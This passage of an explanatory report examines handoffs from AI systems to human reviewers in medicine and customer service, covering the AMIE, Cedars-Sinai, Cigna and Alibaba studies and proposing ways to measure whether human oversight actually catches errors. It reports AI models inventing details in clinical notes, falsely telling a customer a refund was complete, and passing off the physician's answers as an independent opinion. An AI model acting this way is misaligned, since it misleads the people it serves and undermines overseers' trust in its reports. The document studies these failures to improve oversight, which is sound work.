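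A physician also watched every chat live and corrected errors with the patient afterwards. In one case, AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. That mistake was easy to spot, but a wrong dose might not be. An operator without such a supervisor would have to rely on the patient or the clinician to notice errors.

The clinic's usual booking process can lose facts too. Two patients had to leave the study because they turned out to want help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem, which the study excluded, but the clinic had booked them for something else. A fair test would compare the AI's note with the information the clinician would otherwise have had, which for these two patients was the wrong reason for the visit.

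### What a single-arm study can show

The AMIE study was a single-arm study, so every patient used AMIE. This design can show whether a clinic can run the system, whether patients will finish the chat, and roughly how often something goes badly wrong. The supervising physicians never had to stop any of the 100 conversations for safety reasons, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100. This result applies only to similar patients, since the study excluded people who needed emergency care or lacked a laptop or desktop computer.

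A single-arm study can't show whether visits went better than they would have without the note. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), two researchers at Google, acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that without a controlled comparison, the study does not support quantitative claims about AMIE's efficacy compared with the usual workflow.

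A comparison with patients who never used AMIE would not show whether visits improved because of the clinician's note or because the patient had rehearsed in the chat. Clinicians noticed that patients who had talked to AMIE arrived with their thoughts in order and told a clearer story, so the chat alone might improve visits. To separate the two effects, every patient could have the chat while a random half of the clinicians received the note. If visits went equally well in both groups, the clinic could keep the chat and stop sending the notes.

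### How to test a handoff note

An operator can measure both kinds of loss on a modest sample of past conversations, say 100, before trying anything on live users.

Two people who do the receiver's job first read each conversation without seeing the AI's note, and each lists what they would need to know before acting. For the man with chest pain, the list would include when the pain began, the ache in his arm and the blood thinner. The two readers then agree on a single list. A second reader is worth paying for because experts often disagree. In the nine-hospital I-PASS study, the paired doctors agreed on how to classify an incident 70 percent of the time. The readers should also list important questions that the AI failed to ask, but separately, so that nobody counts them as faults in the note.

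Next, the operator scores the note in two ways:

share of facts that arrive = listed facts in the note / all listed facts

share of statements that are false = statements the conversation contradicts or does not support / all statements in the note

Neither score is enough alone. A note that reads "chest pain, please assess" is accurate but leaves out almost everything useful, while a very long note may include every fact along with several invented ones. The scorers should also mark which errors could change the decision. If the man never mentioned allergies and the note reads "no known allergies", a doctor may not ask about them, so the invention could do more harm than an omission. Serious inventions may be rare enough to need a larger sample. Finding none in 300 notes would suggest a true rate below about 1 percent.

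The operator can quiz receivers just before their first reply to find out what they know about the case. The quiz needs only a few questions from the list and one about what the user is likely to need next. At least one question should have no answer in the conversation, because a receiver who answers it confidently is guessing or has believed a made-up detail. People read more carefully when they expect a quiz, so it is best to use practice cases or a small random sample of live ones, and to assume the scores somewhat overstate what receivers usually know.

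Suppose the list has ten facts per case, the note contains eight, and receivers know six when they begin to reply. The note omits two facts, and receivers miss two of those it includes. If the operator expands the note to include all ten and receivers still absorb three-quarters of it, they will know seven or eight. But if the extra length means they absorb only half, they will know five, one fewer than before.

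Finally, the operator can count the questions that users have to answer twice. This requires only ordinary transcripts, not a quiz, so the operator can do it continuously. The count should separate asking again ("Are you on any medication?") from confirming ("You take a blood thinner, is that right?"). Confirming shows that the receiver got the fact and lets the user correct it. A low count is a good sign only if the handoff note is accurate, since a receiver who trusts a false note will also ask few questions.

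### Full transcripts or short summaries

A transcript includes everything the user typed and introduces no new mistakes. It also preserves details that a summary tends to lose, such as a patient calling the pain "nothing really" three times. But at 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word transcript takes eight minutes to read, while a 150-word summary takes just over half a minute. Few agents can keep a customer waiting for eight minutes, although a clinician preparing for the next day might have time to read the transcript of a difficult case.

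A long text is also hard to hold in mind. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the main factor in whether drivers took over successfully. Reading a chat is a very different task, so this is only a hint that some receivers will cope with a long transcript much worse than others.

For most handoffs, the best choice is probably a short summary with each line linked to the passage it came from in the transcript. A doctor who doubts that the man takes a blood thinner can then check in seconds. The summary should separate what the user reported from what the AI concluded. The physicians who supervised AMIE warned that clinicians might settle on a diagnosis too early, and a receiver may do this more readily if the AI's guess is mixed in with the patient's own statements.

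The user can also check the summary before it goes to the receiving person. AMIE does something similar, repeating its understanding to the patient and inviting corrections before it suggests a diagnosis. The user's check should catch a wrong date or a misunderstood symptom. It will catch fewer omissions, because a patient who doesn't know blood thinners matter may not notice that they're missing from the summary.

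The operator can test these choices by randomly assigning cases to a summary alone, a transcript alone or both. All receivers would take the same quiz, and the operator would compare their scores, the time to the first useful reply and the number of repeated questions. The best option may differ between a two-minute billing chat and an hour's conversation about a complicated illness, so the sample should include enough of each.

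Privacy is another reason not to send the transcript by default. Fewer than half of the patients in the AMIE study felt the system would keep their information confidential, even though they had signed a consent form. The concern is greater on an anonymous crisis line. A chatbot could instead offer to draft a few sentences for the user to edit, then read out or paste into the helpline's chat. Someone who dreads explaining everything again would have a way to begin, and could leave out whatever they did not want the counsellor to know.

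## Check whether the receiving person improves the decision

A doctor who has read a complete and accurate handover note can still make a worse decision than the AI would have made. Suppose physicians sign off on the prescription renewals that an AI proposes, and the operator reports that they approve 98 percent. The rate could be this high because the AI is nearly always right, or because the physicians are rubber-stamping, which means approving proposals without a check that could have changed them.

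A lower approval rate is no easier to interpret, because a physician who changes a fifth of the proposals may be catching mistakes or replacing good plans with worse ones.

### The correction rate and the spoiling rate

Two rates separate these explanations:

correction rate = wrong proposals the reviewer puts right / all wrong proposals

spoiling rate = right proposals the reviewer makes wrong / all right proposals

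Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 and spoils 30 of the 950 that were right. The correction rate is 40 percent and the spoiling rate is 3.2 percent. The review raises the number of errors from 50 to 60 (50 − 20 + 30).

If the reviewer changed nothing else, the approval rate is 95 percent, the same as the share of proposals that were right. The reviewer would look perfect on a dashboard that tracks this rate, despite making the decisions worse.

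Even a low spoiling rate does a lot of damage here because there are 19 right proposals for every wrong one. Write e for the share of proposals that are wrong, c for the correction rate and s for the spoiling rate. Review reduces the number of errors only if c · e is greater than s · (1 − e), which rearranges to:

e > s / (c + s)

For this reviewer, the right-hand side is about 0.07, so the review helps if the AI is wrong more than about 7 percent of the time and does harm if the AI is wrong less often.

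The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If the 20 corrections stopped dangerous drug combinations and the 30 new errors were unnecessary blood tests, patients probably gained from the review. An evaluator should weight each change by the harm it prevents or causes, as in the net-benefit formula.

To measure the two rates, an operator needs a judgement of the right answer that doesn't depend on the AI or the reviewer. Independent experts can provide one for each case in a random sample, ideally without knowing which answers came from the AI and which from the reviewer. The sample has to include approved proposals, because those contain the errors the reviewer missed. It also has to be large, because a sample of 1,000 with 50 wrong proposals would only narrow this reviewer's correction rate to between about 28 and 54 percent.

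### Experiments with wrong suggestions

One reason for a low correction rate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers can measure it by planting wrong suggestions and counting how many people follow them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

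Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 19.8 percent of the time and the most experienced 45.5 percent. These figures can be converted into correction and spoiling rates. Combined with the share of suggestions that were wrong, 30 percent, they also give a rough estimate of how many errors would remain after review.

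| Radiologists | Correction rate | Spoiling rate | Errors per 100 mammograms after review (30 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38 |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36 |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29 |

On this estimate, only the most experienced radiologists did better than a machine that was wrong 30% of the time, and only slightly. The spoiling rates may overstate the problem, since careful radiologists can disagree about neighbouring categories on the scale.

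The review *Augmentation or erosion* warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and its error rate was high. It is unclear whether correction rates in a working clinic would be higher or lower. They could be even lower, because people have less reason to stay alert when a tool is wrong in 2 cases out of 40 than when it is wrong in 12.

The experiment compared mammograms with right suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, so it can't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images with no suggestion. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* made that comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with an AI's markings and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable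 in 63.3 percent of readings without the markings and 23.3 percent with them. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3 percent both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, too few to conclude that wrong markings don't affect very experienced readers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the advice, and about 70 percent of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

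Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent and the group with faulty advice averaged 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The faulty-advice group still got sound advice on three of its cases, so the drop on the faulty ones was probably larger than 14 points.

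The trial shows that bad AI advice is worse than good AI advice, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. It also gives a reason to doubt that training alone is enough, although an untrained group might have done worse.

### Signing off in bulk

In these experiments, people had time to think and still followed wrong suggestions. A reviewer with no time to look at the case is even less likely to correct them.

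The American insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to check whether a test or treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a company doctor who reviews claims. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in about 10 seconds.

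At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Two minutes each would have taken 10,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors reject claims without examining them. In a public reply, it said that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims subject to PxDx, that the denials are less than 1 percent of all its claims, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial. According to the Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. Cigna also says these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care.

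Cigna says the technology only matches codes and involves no artificial intelligence, and in court it denied that the technology is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). This has limited relevance to judging a sign-off, because the doctor's task is the same whether the proposal comes from a list of codes or a language model.

The records don't show how many denials were wrong. Many may have been right, since the list was meant to catch tests that the diagnosis didn't justify. But 1.2 seconds isn't long enough to open a patient's file, so the doctors could hardly have corrected an error that showed only in the file. A $350 blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read van Terheyden's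 records and overturned the refusal.

Appeals may reveal few such mistakes. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If a sign-off is wrong and nobody complains, the operator will count it as a success.

### What physicians changed in guardrailed AMIE's plans

A sign-off can fail even when reviewers work carefully. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* tested this kind of sign-off with "guardrailed" AMIE, the version of Google's system that takes a patient's history but leaves individual advice to a physician. The physician can edit the AI's proposed diagnosis, plan and message to the patient, then approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

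The researchers had actors play 60 invented cases in text chats. For comparison, the actors also went through each case with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and with an early-career physician, both of whom worked under the same restriction. The reviewing physicians didn't know who had taken the history.

The reviewers approved AMIE's message in 93.3 percent of cases, with or without edits. But across all groups, they saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40 percent of the sections they read. They often added tests or moved the patient to more urgent care. They also removed invented details and shortened AMIE's long notes.

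Independent physicians judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases, made it worse in 13 and left it about as good in the other 43. The edits improved the plan's follow-up arrangements but worsened its choice of tests. The raters also thought the reviewer had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3 percent of cases.

When the same kind of reviewer edited notes by human clinicians, the diagnosis tended to improve, probably because those notes left more to correct. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis matched the intended one in 81.7 percent of cases, compared with 63.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 percent for the early-career physicians. As in the worked example, a reviewer who improves a weaker author's diagnoses can make a stronger author's diagnoses worse.

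Reviewing a case took about 40 percent less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That saving may not hold up, because the two studies had different participants and most doctors don't consult by typing. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, also report that the reviewers found the work mentally demanding, so someone who reviews one case well may not do as well after many in a row.

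The study's results may also understate what a reviewer can contribute. The reviewers had no training in the task and could not question the patient or arrange an examination. The patients were actors following scripts, so an examination would not have revealed signs such as an abnormal heartbeat. The raters may have missed some benefits, since physicians disagree about how cautious a plan should be, and the reviewers did consistently remove invented details. On the evidence of these 60 cases, though, a physician who only reads and edits the AI's work shouldn't count as a safeguard for the diagnosis.

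### AI advice and physicians' decisions in real visits

A study at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic in the United States, comes closer to ordinary practice. Patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat developed by the company K Health. The AI suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and the patient then has a video visit with a physician. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues) examined 461 of these visits from June and July 2024.

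The AI and the physician agreed fully in 262 of 461 visits (56.8 percent). Experienced physicians scored both sets of recommendations in all 199 disagreements and in 85 of the agreements, and the researchers weighted the scores to represent all the visits. The AI's recommendations were better in 20.8 percent of visits, the physician's were better in 11.3 percent, and the two were equal in 67.9 percent. The scorers rated 2.8 percent of the AI's recommendations and 4.6 percent of the physicians' as potentially harmful.

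The physicians and the AI had different weaknesses. The physicians more often left out a useful test or departed from guidelines, for example by prescribing antibiotics for a virus. The AI sent too many people to emergency departments. It also couldn't see a patient's eye or mouth, or notice when someone told the physician something different from what they had typed.

The physicians could see the AI's advice only by scrolling down, and the researchers don't know whether they read it. The study compares the AI's answer f with the human's answer h on the same cases, but it doesn't test a sign-off, because a physician who didn't follow a good suggestion may not have seen it.

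Several features of the study may have favoured the AI. The scorers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and they worked from transcripts, so they could not see what the physician had seen on video. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the scoring. The study covered only symptoms on which the AI had proved accurate, and it excluded 133 cases in which the AI had withheld its advice because its confidence was too low. A deferral policy would send those cases to a person, so the study provides little evidence on whether physicians do better on them. Nobody followed up the patients, so we don't know who got well.

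Even so, a good reviewer would be valuable. The AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1 percent of visits, the physician's in 67.1 percent, and both in 58.3 percent, so at least one of the two was optimal in about 86 percent (77.1 + 67.1 − 58.3). Someone who always picked the better answer would beat the AI alone by about 9 percentage points. But it can be hard to tell which answer is better, as the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions show.

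The gap between the AI and the physician also depends on the problem. For urinary symptoms, the AI did better in 40.8 percent of visits and the physician in 9.2 percent. For vaginal symptoms, each did better in 14.4 percent. A clinic that required sign-off for both types of symptoms would probably gain more from it for one type than for the other.

### Measure again when the model changes

A reviewer can lose their advantage over an AI because the AI improves, even if the reviewer gets no worse. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate in the worked example from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the reviewer's two rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer corrects 4 of the 10 wrong ones and spoils about 31 of the 990 right ones. The review therefore raises the number of errors from 10 to about 37, almost quadrupling it, whereas with the old model it raised the number by a fifth.

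In practice the rates would also change, and nobody can tell in advance how. A reviewer who rarely meets an error may start to approve everything, which would lower both rates. The remaining errors may be subtle and harder to catch, or they may be cases where the AI lacks a fact that any doctor would notice on entering the room, and these should be easy to correct.

The tests described here used AI systems from 2024 and 2025 that newer models have since replaced, so an operator should measure both rates again whenever it changes the model, using recent cases and measuring each type separately. A physician might no longer improve decisions about routine renewals but still catch dangerous mistakes for patients who take eight medicines. These numbers would make it much easier to judge Utah's plan to move its prescription pilot from approval of every prescription to review of a sample.

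### Do oversight rules protect people?

Laws often require a person to take part in a decision without requiring evidence that the person improves it. Many American states expect an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The European Union's AI Act will require that people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. A reviewer could have all of these abilities and still correct very few errors.

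In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Second, if everyone still assumes that a person will catch the mistakes, a government can adopt a faulty or unjust system that it might otherwise have had to reject. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility when the system causes harm, because a human made the final decision.

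Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review both before the system went into use.

The experiments on automation bias support his first point, and Cigna shows how the second could work in a private company. A doctor's signature on a denial letter suggests that a doctor considered the case. In 2025 a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to proceed. The plaintiffs argue that their health plans promised a review by a medical director, according to U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courthouse News quotes the judge's objection to letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was considering only whether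 the plaintiffs had a case to argue. The two sides were still taking depositions in August 2026, according to U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

Defenders of human review can reply that it also provides accountability, since a physician who signs can lose their licence. But holding the physician accountable is fair only if they had enough time and information to decide differently. Otherwise they take the blame for a decision the operator effectively made.

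A handoff can also let someone appeal a decision. Van Terheyden got his money because a person outside the company was willing to read his records. His case is a good argument for independent review on request, but a weaker one for having the company's own doctors approve every case beforehand, since two of them had already signed off on the refusal.

The argument for human review is most convincing when the reviewer knows something about the patient that the AI doesn't. The physicians at Cedars-Sinai Connect did better when the patient's story changed during the visit or when they could see the problem on video. A rule that required the reviewer to talk to the patient, not just sign off, would protect this advantage.

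Green's critique and this reply are compatible. An operator can keep human review for accountability or appeal, but it shouldn't claim the review makes decisions more accurate unless it has measured the correction and spoiling rates.

### Ways to make review work better

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch recommends showing users how probable each AI output is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These ideas are sensible, but explanations also carry a risk. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) describes a review of 45 studies that found AI systems that give reasons can increase trust but may also lead clinicians to trust incorrect advice.

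A more demanding remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps before seeing it, and could then revise them. In both groups, the AI then compared its analysis with the physician's.

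Physicians who judged first scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. The 3-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

Judging first may still be useful despite this result. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, so being influenced by it was usually a good thing. Judging first should matter most when the AI is wrong, but the researchers didn't plant errors. Even so, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis, though they rose in 52.

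In a sample of the trial's cases where the physician went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. The AI was apparently copying the physician's answers, which were already in the conversation. An operator that wants two independent opinions has to store the AI's answer before the AI can see the human's.

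When the person judges a case before seeing the AI's answer, the operator gets both answers and can compare them. But a physician who has to work through every case from the beginning will lose much of the time that sign-off was meant to save. Judging first therefore makes most sense for difficult cases and a small random sample of the others.

Operators can use a less expensive method, which is to add proposals they know are wrong to the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer corrects. A safeguard stops these test cases from reaching patients. This measures the correction rate within weeks, without waiting for patients to become ill. If 2 percent of the queue were test cases, a reviewer would see 50 in every 2,500 proposals. Knowing that some proposals are deliberately wrong may also keep reviewers alert.

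Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A tenfold overdose is a poor test of whether a reviewer would notice a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. The best errors to plant are real ones that the AI made earlier. The operator should also include some unusual proposals that are correct. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting anything odd, and the test would encourage spoiling.

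Workload limits deal with the problem at Cigna more directly. An operator can cap the number of cases per shift, or check whether reviewers open the patient's file before they approve. A minimum time per case is easy to enforce, but reviewers can satisfy it by waiting for the timer to run out. These limits make it possible for reviewers to think about each case but don't guarantee that they will. They also lengthen the queue unless the operator hires more reviewers or sends them fewer cases. Sending fewer is often better, since a careful review of 100 doubtful proposals may prevent more harm than a glance at 1,000.

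The last remedy is a second review of a random sample. Another expert decides each sampled case without seeing the AI's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. Unlike seeding, this finds errors the AI really makes, and it measures both rates. It is expensive because most sampled cases will turn out to be fine. Zeltzer and colleagues' sampling method reduces the cost. An operator can send the second reviewer every changed proposal and a random share of the approved ones, then weight the results to represent all cases. The approved ones are needed because the AI and the first reviewer may have made the same mistake.

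A second review done after a decision has taken effect may be too late to help that patient, but the operator can use it to decide whether to keep the sign-off. Most operators could reasonably combine a workload that gives reviewers time for a real check, seeded cases throughout the year, and a second review of a sample of decisions after each change of model. If the reviewers still introduce more errors than they correct, the operator should move them to cases where they do better than the AI.

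## Measure resolution in customer service: the Alibaba experiment

In customer service, a human agent usually takes over the conversation instead of approving what the AI proposes. A busy online shop can study these live transfers on a large scale because it handles thousands of chats a day and can see which customers come back.

The most detailed evidence comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment from August 2024 in which an AI handled some customers' problems while workers supervised it. In one transcript of a successful takeover, a customer had paid 653 for an order but was refunded only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker then took over, found that the customer had not claimed back a service fee, and refunded the rest.

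### How the experiment worked

Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. For the first 14 days of August, everyone handled all their chats themselves. For the next 17 days, the 302 workers in the treatment group had the AI, while the 345 in the control group continued without it. The data cover 680,676 chats.

The platform labelled chats about standard problems, many of them involving payments, as AI-eligible. These made up 5.8 percent of all chats. In the treatment group, the AI began each AI-eligible chat and followed the same written procedures as the workers. The worker assigned to the chat could take over at any time. Two monitoring programs could also pass the chat to the worker, one when the request went beyond what the AI could do (a technical escalation) and the other when the customer's words suggested frustration or doubt (an emotional escalation). After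 a takeover, the worker finished the chat alone.

Workers took over from the AI in 65 percent of the AI-eligible chats that the researchers later analysed by type, so handoffs were routine. Workers had about three chats open at once on average, which left them little time to watch the AI.

The researchers measured each chat's duration, the customer's rating from 1 to 5, and repeat contact, which means the customer contacted the platform again about the same issue within seven days. Customers rated 17 percent of chats and made repeat contact after 43 percent. Ni, Wang and colleagues' *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an earlier Alibaba experiment, also used repeat contact to judge whether problems were solved, but its AI only assisted human workers, with no handoff.

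Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI by comparing how much each group's results changed between the two periods. For example, if ratings fell by 0.3 in the treatment group and rose by 0.1 in the control group, the estimated effect would be a fall of 0.4.

### Faster chats and lower ratings

In AI-eligible chats, duration fell by 16.8 percent and ratings fell by 0.412 points. Repeat contact rose by 2.3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

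The AI may still have changed repeat contact. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 5.2. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The service with the AI may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

Customers probably still saved time on average. The average chat in the study lasted 462 seconds, and if AI-eligible chats were about that long, the AI saved each customer a little over a minute. An extra 2.3 repeat chats per 100 customers would add back about 11 seconds per customer on average. But only the customers who have to come back spend that extra time, and they also have the annoyance of starting again.

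The AI also affected customers who never talked to it. Ratings of the treatment group's other chats rose by 0.091 points, and those chats became 1.8 percent shorter. Workers switched away from them less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other things. W, the extra harm to other people in the net-benefit formula, therefore seems to have been negative here.

There were about 16 of these other chats for every AI-eligible one, so a small improvement in them could outweigh a large decline in the AI-eligible chats. Weighting the two changes in ratings by their share of chats gives a rise of about 0.06 points. The study's estimate for all chats is 0.055, which could be due to chance. An operator could reasonably conclude that average service got no worse, but the change that improved service for everyone else made it worse for customers with standard problems.

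The AI produced this improvement by doing some of the workers' work, which freed their attention. The handoff shouldn't get the credit, because workers took back part of that work each time they took over. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, find something similar in a mathematical model, where adding a chatbot can make it worthwhile for a firm to have its human agents provide better service, even if it employs the same number of them.

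### Results by type of takeover

Wang and colleagues then matched each AI-eligible chat in the treatment group with a similar chat that a control worker had handled alone. They matched separately for each type of takeover and for the chats that the AI finished without a takeover.

| What happened in the chat | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +19.1% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
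| Emotional escalation | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker chose to take over | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (not significant at the 5 percent level) | −0.524 |
| AI finished alone | 3,874 | −64.6% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |

The paper reports changes in the logarithm of duration as percentage changes. The two are close when a change is small, but the reported 40.8 percent increase is actually about 50 percent, and the reported 64.6 percent decrease is about 48 percent.

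In technical escalations, where a person took over a request the AI couldn't handle, customers ended up about as satisfied as if a person had helped from the start. The confidence interval for the difference in ratings runs from about 0.18 points lower to 0.17 higher, which rules out a drop as large as the average one for AI-eligible chats.

Every outcome was worse after emotional escalations. Chats that workers chose to take over did better than those escalations did. The 9.2-point gap in repeat contact is hard to attribute to chance, but the gap of 0.4 in ratings could easily be due to chance because few of these chats had a rating.

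Chats that the AI finished alone account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, which averages about 0.45 points when each chat type's change is weighted by its share of chats. A study of handoffs could easily overlook these chats. An operator that saw only the overall fall might retrain its workers when the main problem was the AI.

Repeat contact did not rise in those chats, so the researchers suspect that customers disliked how the AI communicated, not its solutions. They may be right, but a customer who believed the AI when it said a refund was complete, or who gave up arguing, would also leave a low rating and not come back.

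### Late takeovers and workers' effort

Emotional escalations tended to happen late in the chat, after the customer had become frustrated. Technical escalations and takeovers started by workers came much earlier. A rough estimate from the paper's averages is that customers went through nearly seven rounds of messages with the AI before an emotional escalation, compared with about three before a technical one. The estimate for emotional escalations is based on workers taking part in about 5.1 rounds afterward, which made up 43 percent of the chat.

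Workers also seemed to try less hard after an emotional escalation. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. The researchers used a language model to score the workers' messages. By its scores, workers took the initiative in 44 percent of chats after an emotional escalation and 58 percent after a technical one. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions after emotional escalations, but their empathy scores were about the same.

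Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will help. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, makes the same argument in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* and suggests workers who deal with frustrated customers should get extra training, incentives and recognition.

The evidence that workers put in less effort is weaker than this explanation suggests. Their share of the chat was smaller mostly because the AI had talked for longer before they took over. The number of rounds after the takeover and workers' average reply time differed little. A worker may also ask fewer questions because the customer has already answered them, or offer a vaguer solution because the AI has already tried the obvious one. The lack of initiative is harder to explain without reduced effort,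 though an angry customer who gives one-word answers leaves a worker less to respond to.

Earlier takeover may still be a good idea. In the refund case, the worker took over right after the AI's wrong answer, and the customer had the rest of the money a few messages later. But workers may have chosen to take over chats they thought they could save, and if so, taking over other chats equally early would help less. Alibaba could test this by setting the frustration monitor to transfer chats at an earlier sign of annoyance for a random half of its workers. It would also have to count the extra takeovers, since some mildly annoyed customers would have got what they wanted from the AI.

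### Why the comparison by type is weaker

Alibaba randomly assigned workers, so the overall results for AI-eligible chats are fairly strong evidence. The results by type depend on matching, because customer frustration was not randomly assigned. The matching used the kind of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the sentiment and urgency of the customer's first message, which comes before frustration develops.

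Suppose that one customer in ten gets frustrated with a payment problem whoever helps, and gives a rating of 2, while the other nine give a 4. A control worker's chats would average 3.8. If the monitor picked out the frustrated customers in the treatment group and the researchers matched them with control chats that started the same way, their ratings would average 1.8 points lower than the control ratings, even though neither the AI nor the takeover had any effect.

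The figures for emotional escalations could therefore make these takeovers look much worse than they were. It would be fairer to run the same frustration monitor on the control workers' chats and compare the flagged customers in the two groups. Even this comparison would miss some of the AI's effect, because the AI may have frustrated customers whom a person would not have.

The same bias makes the low ratings of chats that the AI finished alone more worrying. Neither the worker nor the monitors saw a reason to step in, so these chats should have gone better than average, but their ratings were 0.858 points lower than those of the matched chats.

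Customers left no rating in 83 percent of chats. The treatment and control groups had similar response rates overall, but about 94 percent of their chats were not AI-eligible, so the similarity is weak evidence that response rates matched among the eligible chats. Customers rated 23 percent of chats in the comparison for emotional escalations, but only 15 to 17 percent in the other comparisons. Frustrated customers probably rate more often, so the fall of 0.412 points may give them too much weight.

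Pay could also have affected the results. Workers were paid per chat for AI-eligible chats but could also earn a quality bonus on other chats, so a worker handling both kinds at once had a financial reason to give the AI-eligible ones less attention. This may have made all the takeovers less effective than they would be at a company that rewards good ones, and it may help explain why the workers' other chats improved. It can't explain why workers did less after emotional escalations than after technical ones, since both paid the same.

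The AI was also an early system. Newer models can probably handle many of the requests that led to a technical escalation in 2024. If so, the takeovers that went well will become rarer, and frustrated customers will make up a larger share of those that remain. The average takeover could then look worse even if the service as a whole had improved, so an operator should report results separately for each type of takeover.

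### What the trial leaves out

Customers in the control group dealt with a person from the start. No group had the AI continue alone after a monitor flagged the chat, so the trial can't show what the takeover added. It gives no estimate of the net-benefit formula's H(AI) term for customers who were handed off.

This matters most for emotional escalations, where ratings were 0.928 points lower than with human service. The published results don't show whether these handoffs helped, because we don't know how customers would have rated the AI had it carried on. If they would have rated it two points below human service, the takeover recovered more than half of the loss. But if they would have given the same rating as they did after the takeover, the worker's time was wasted.

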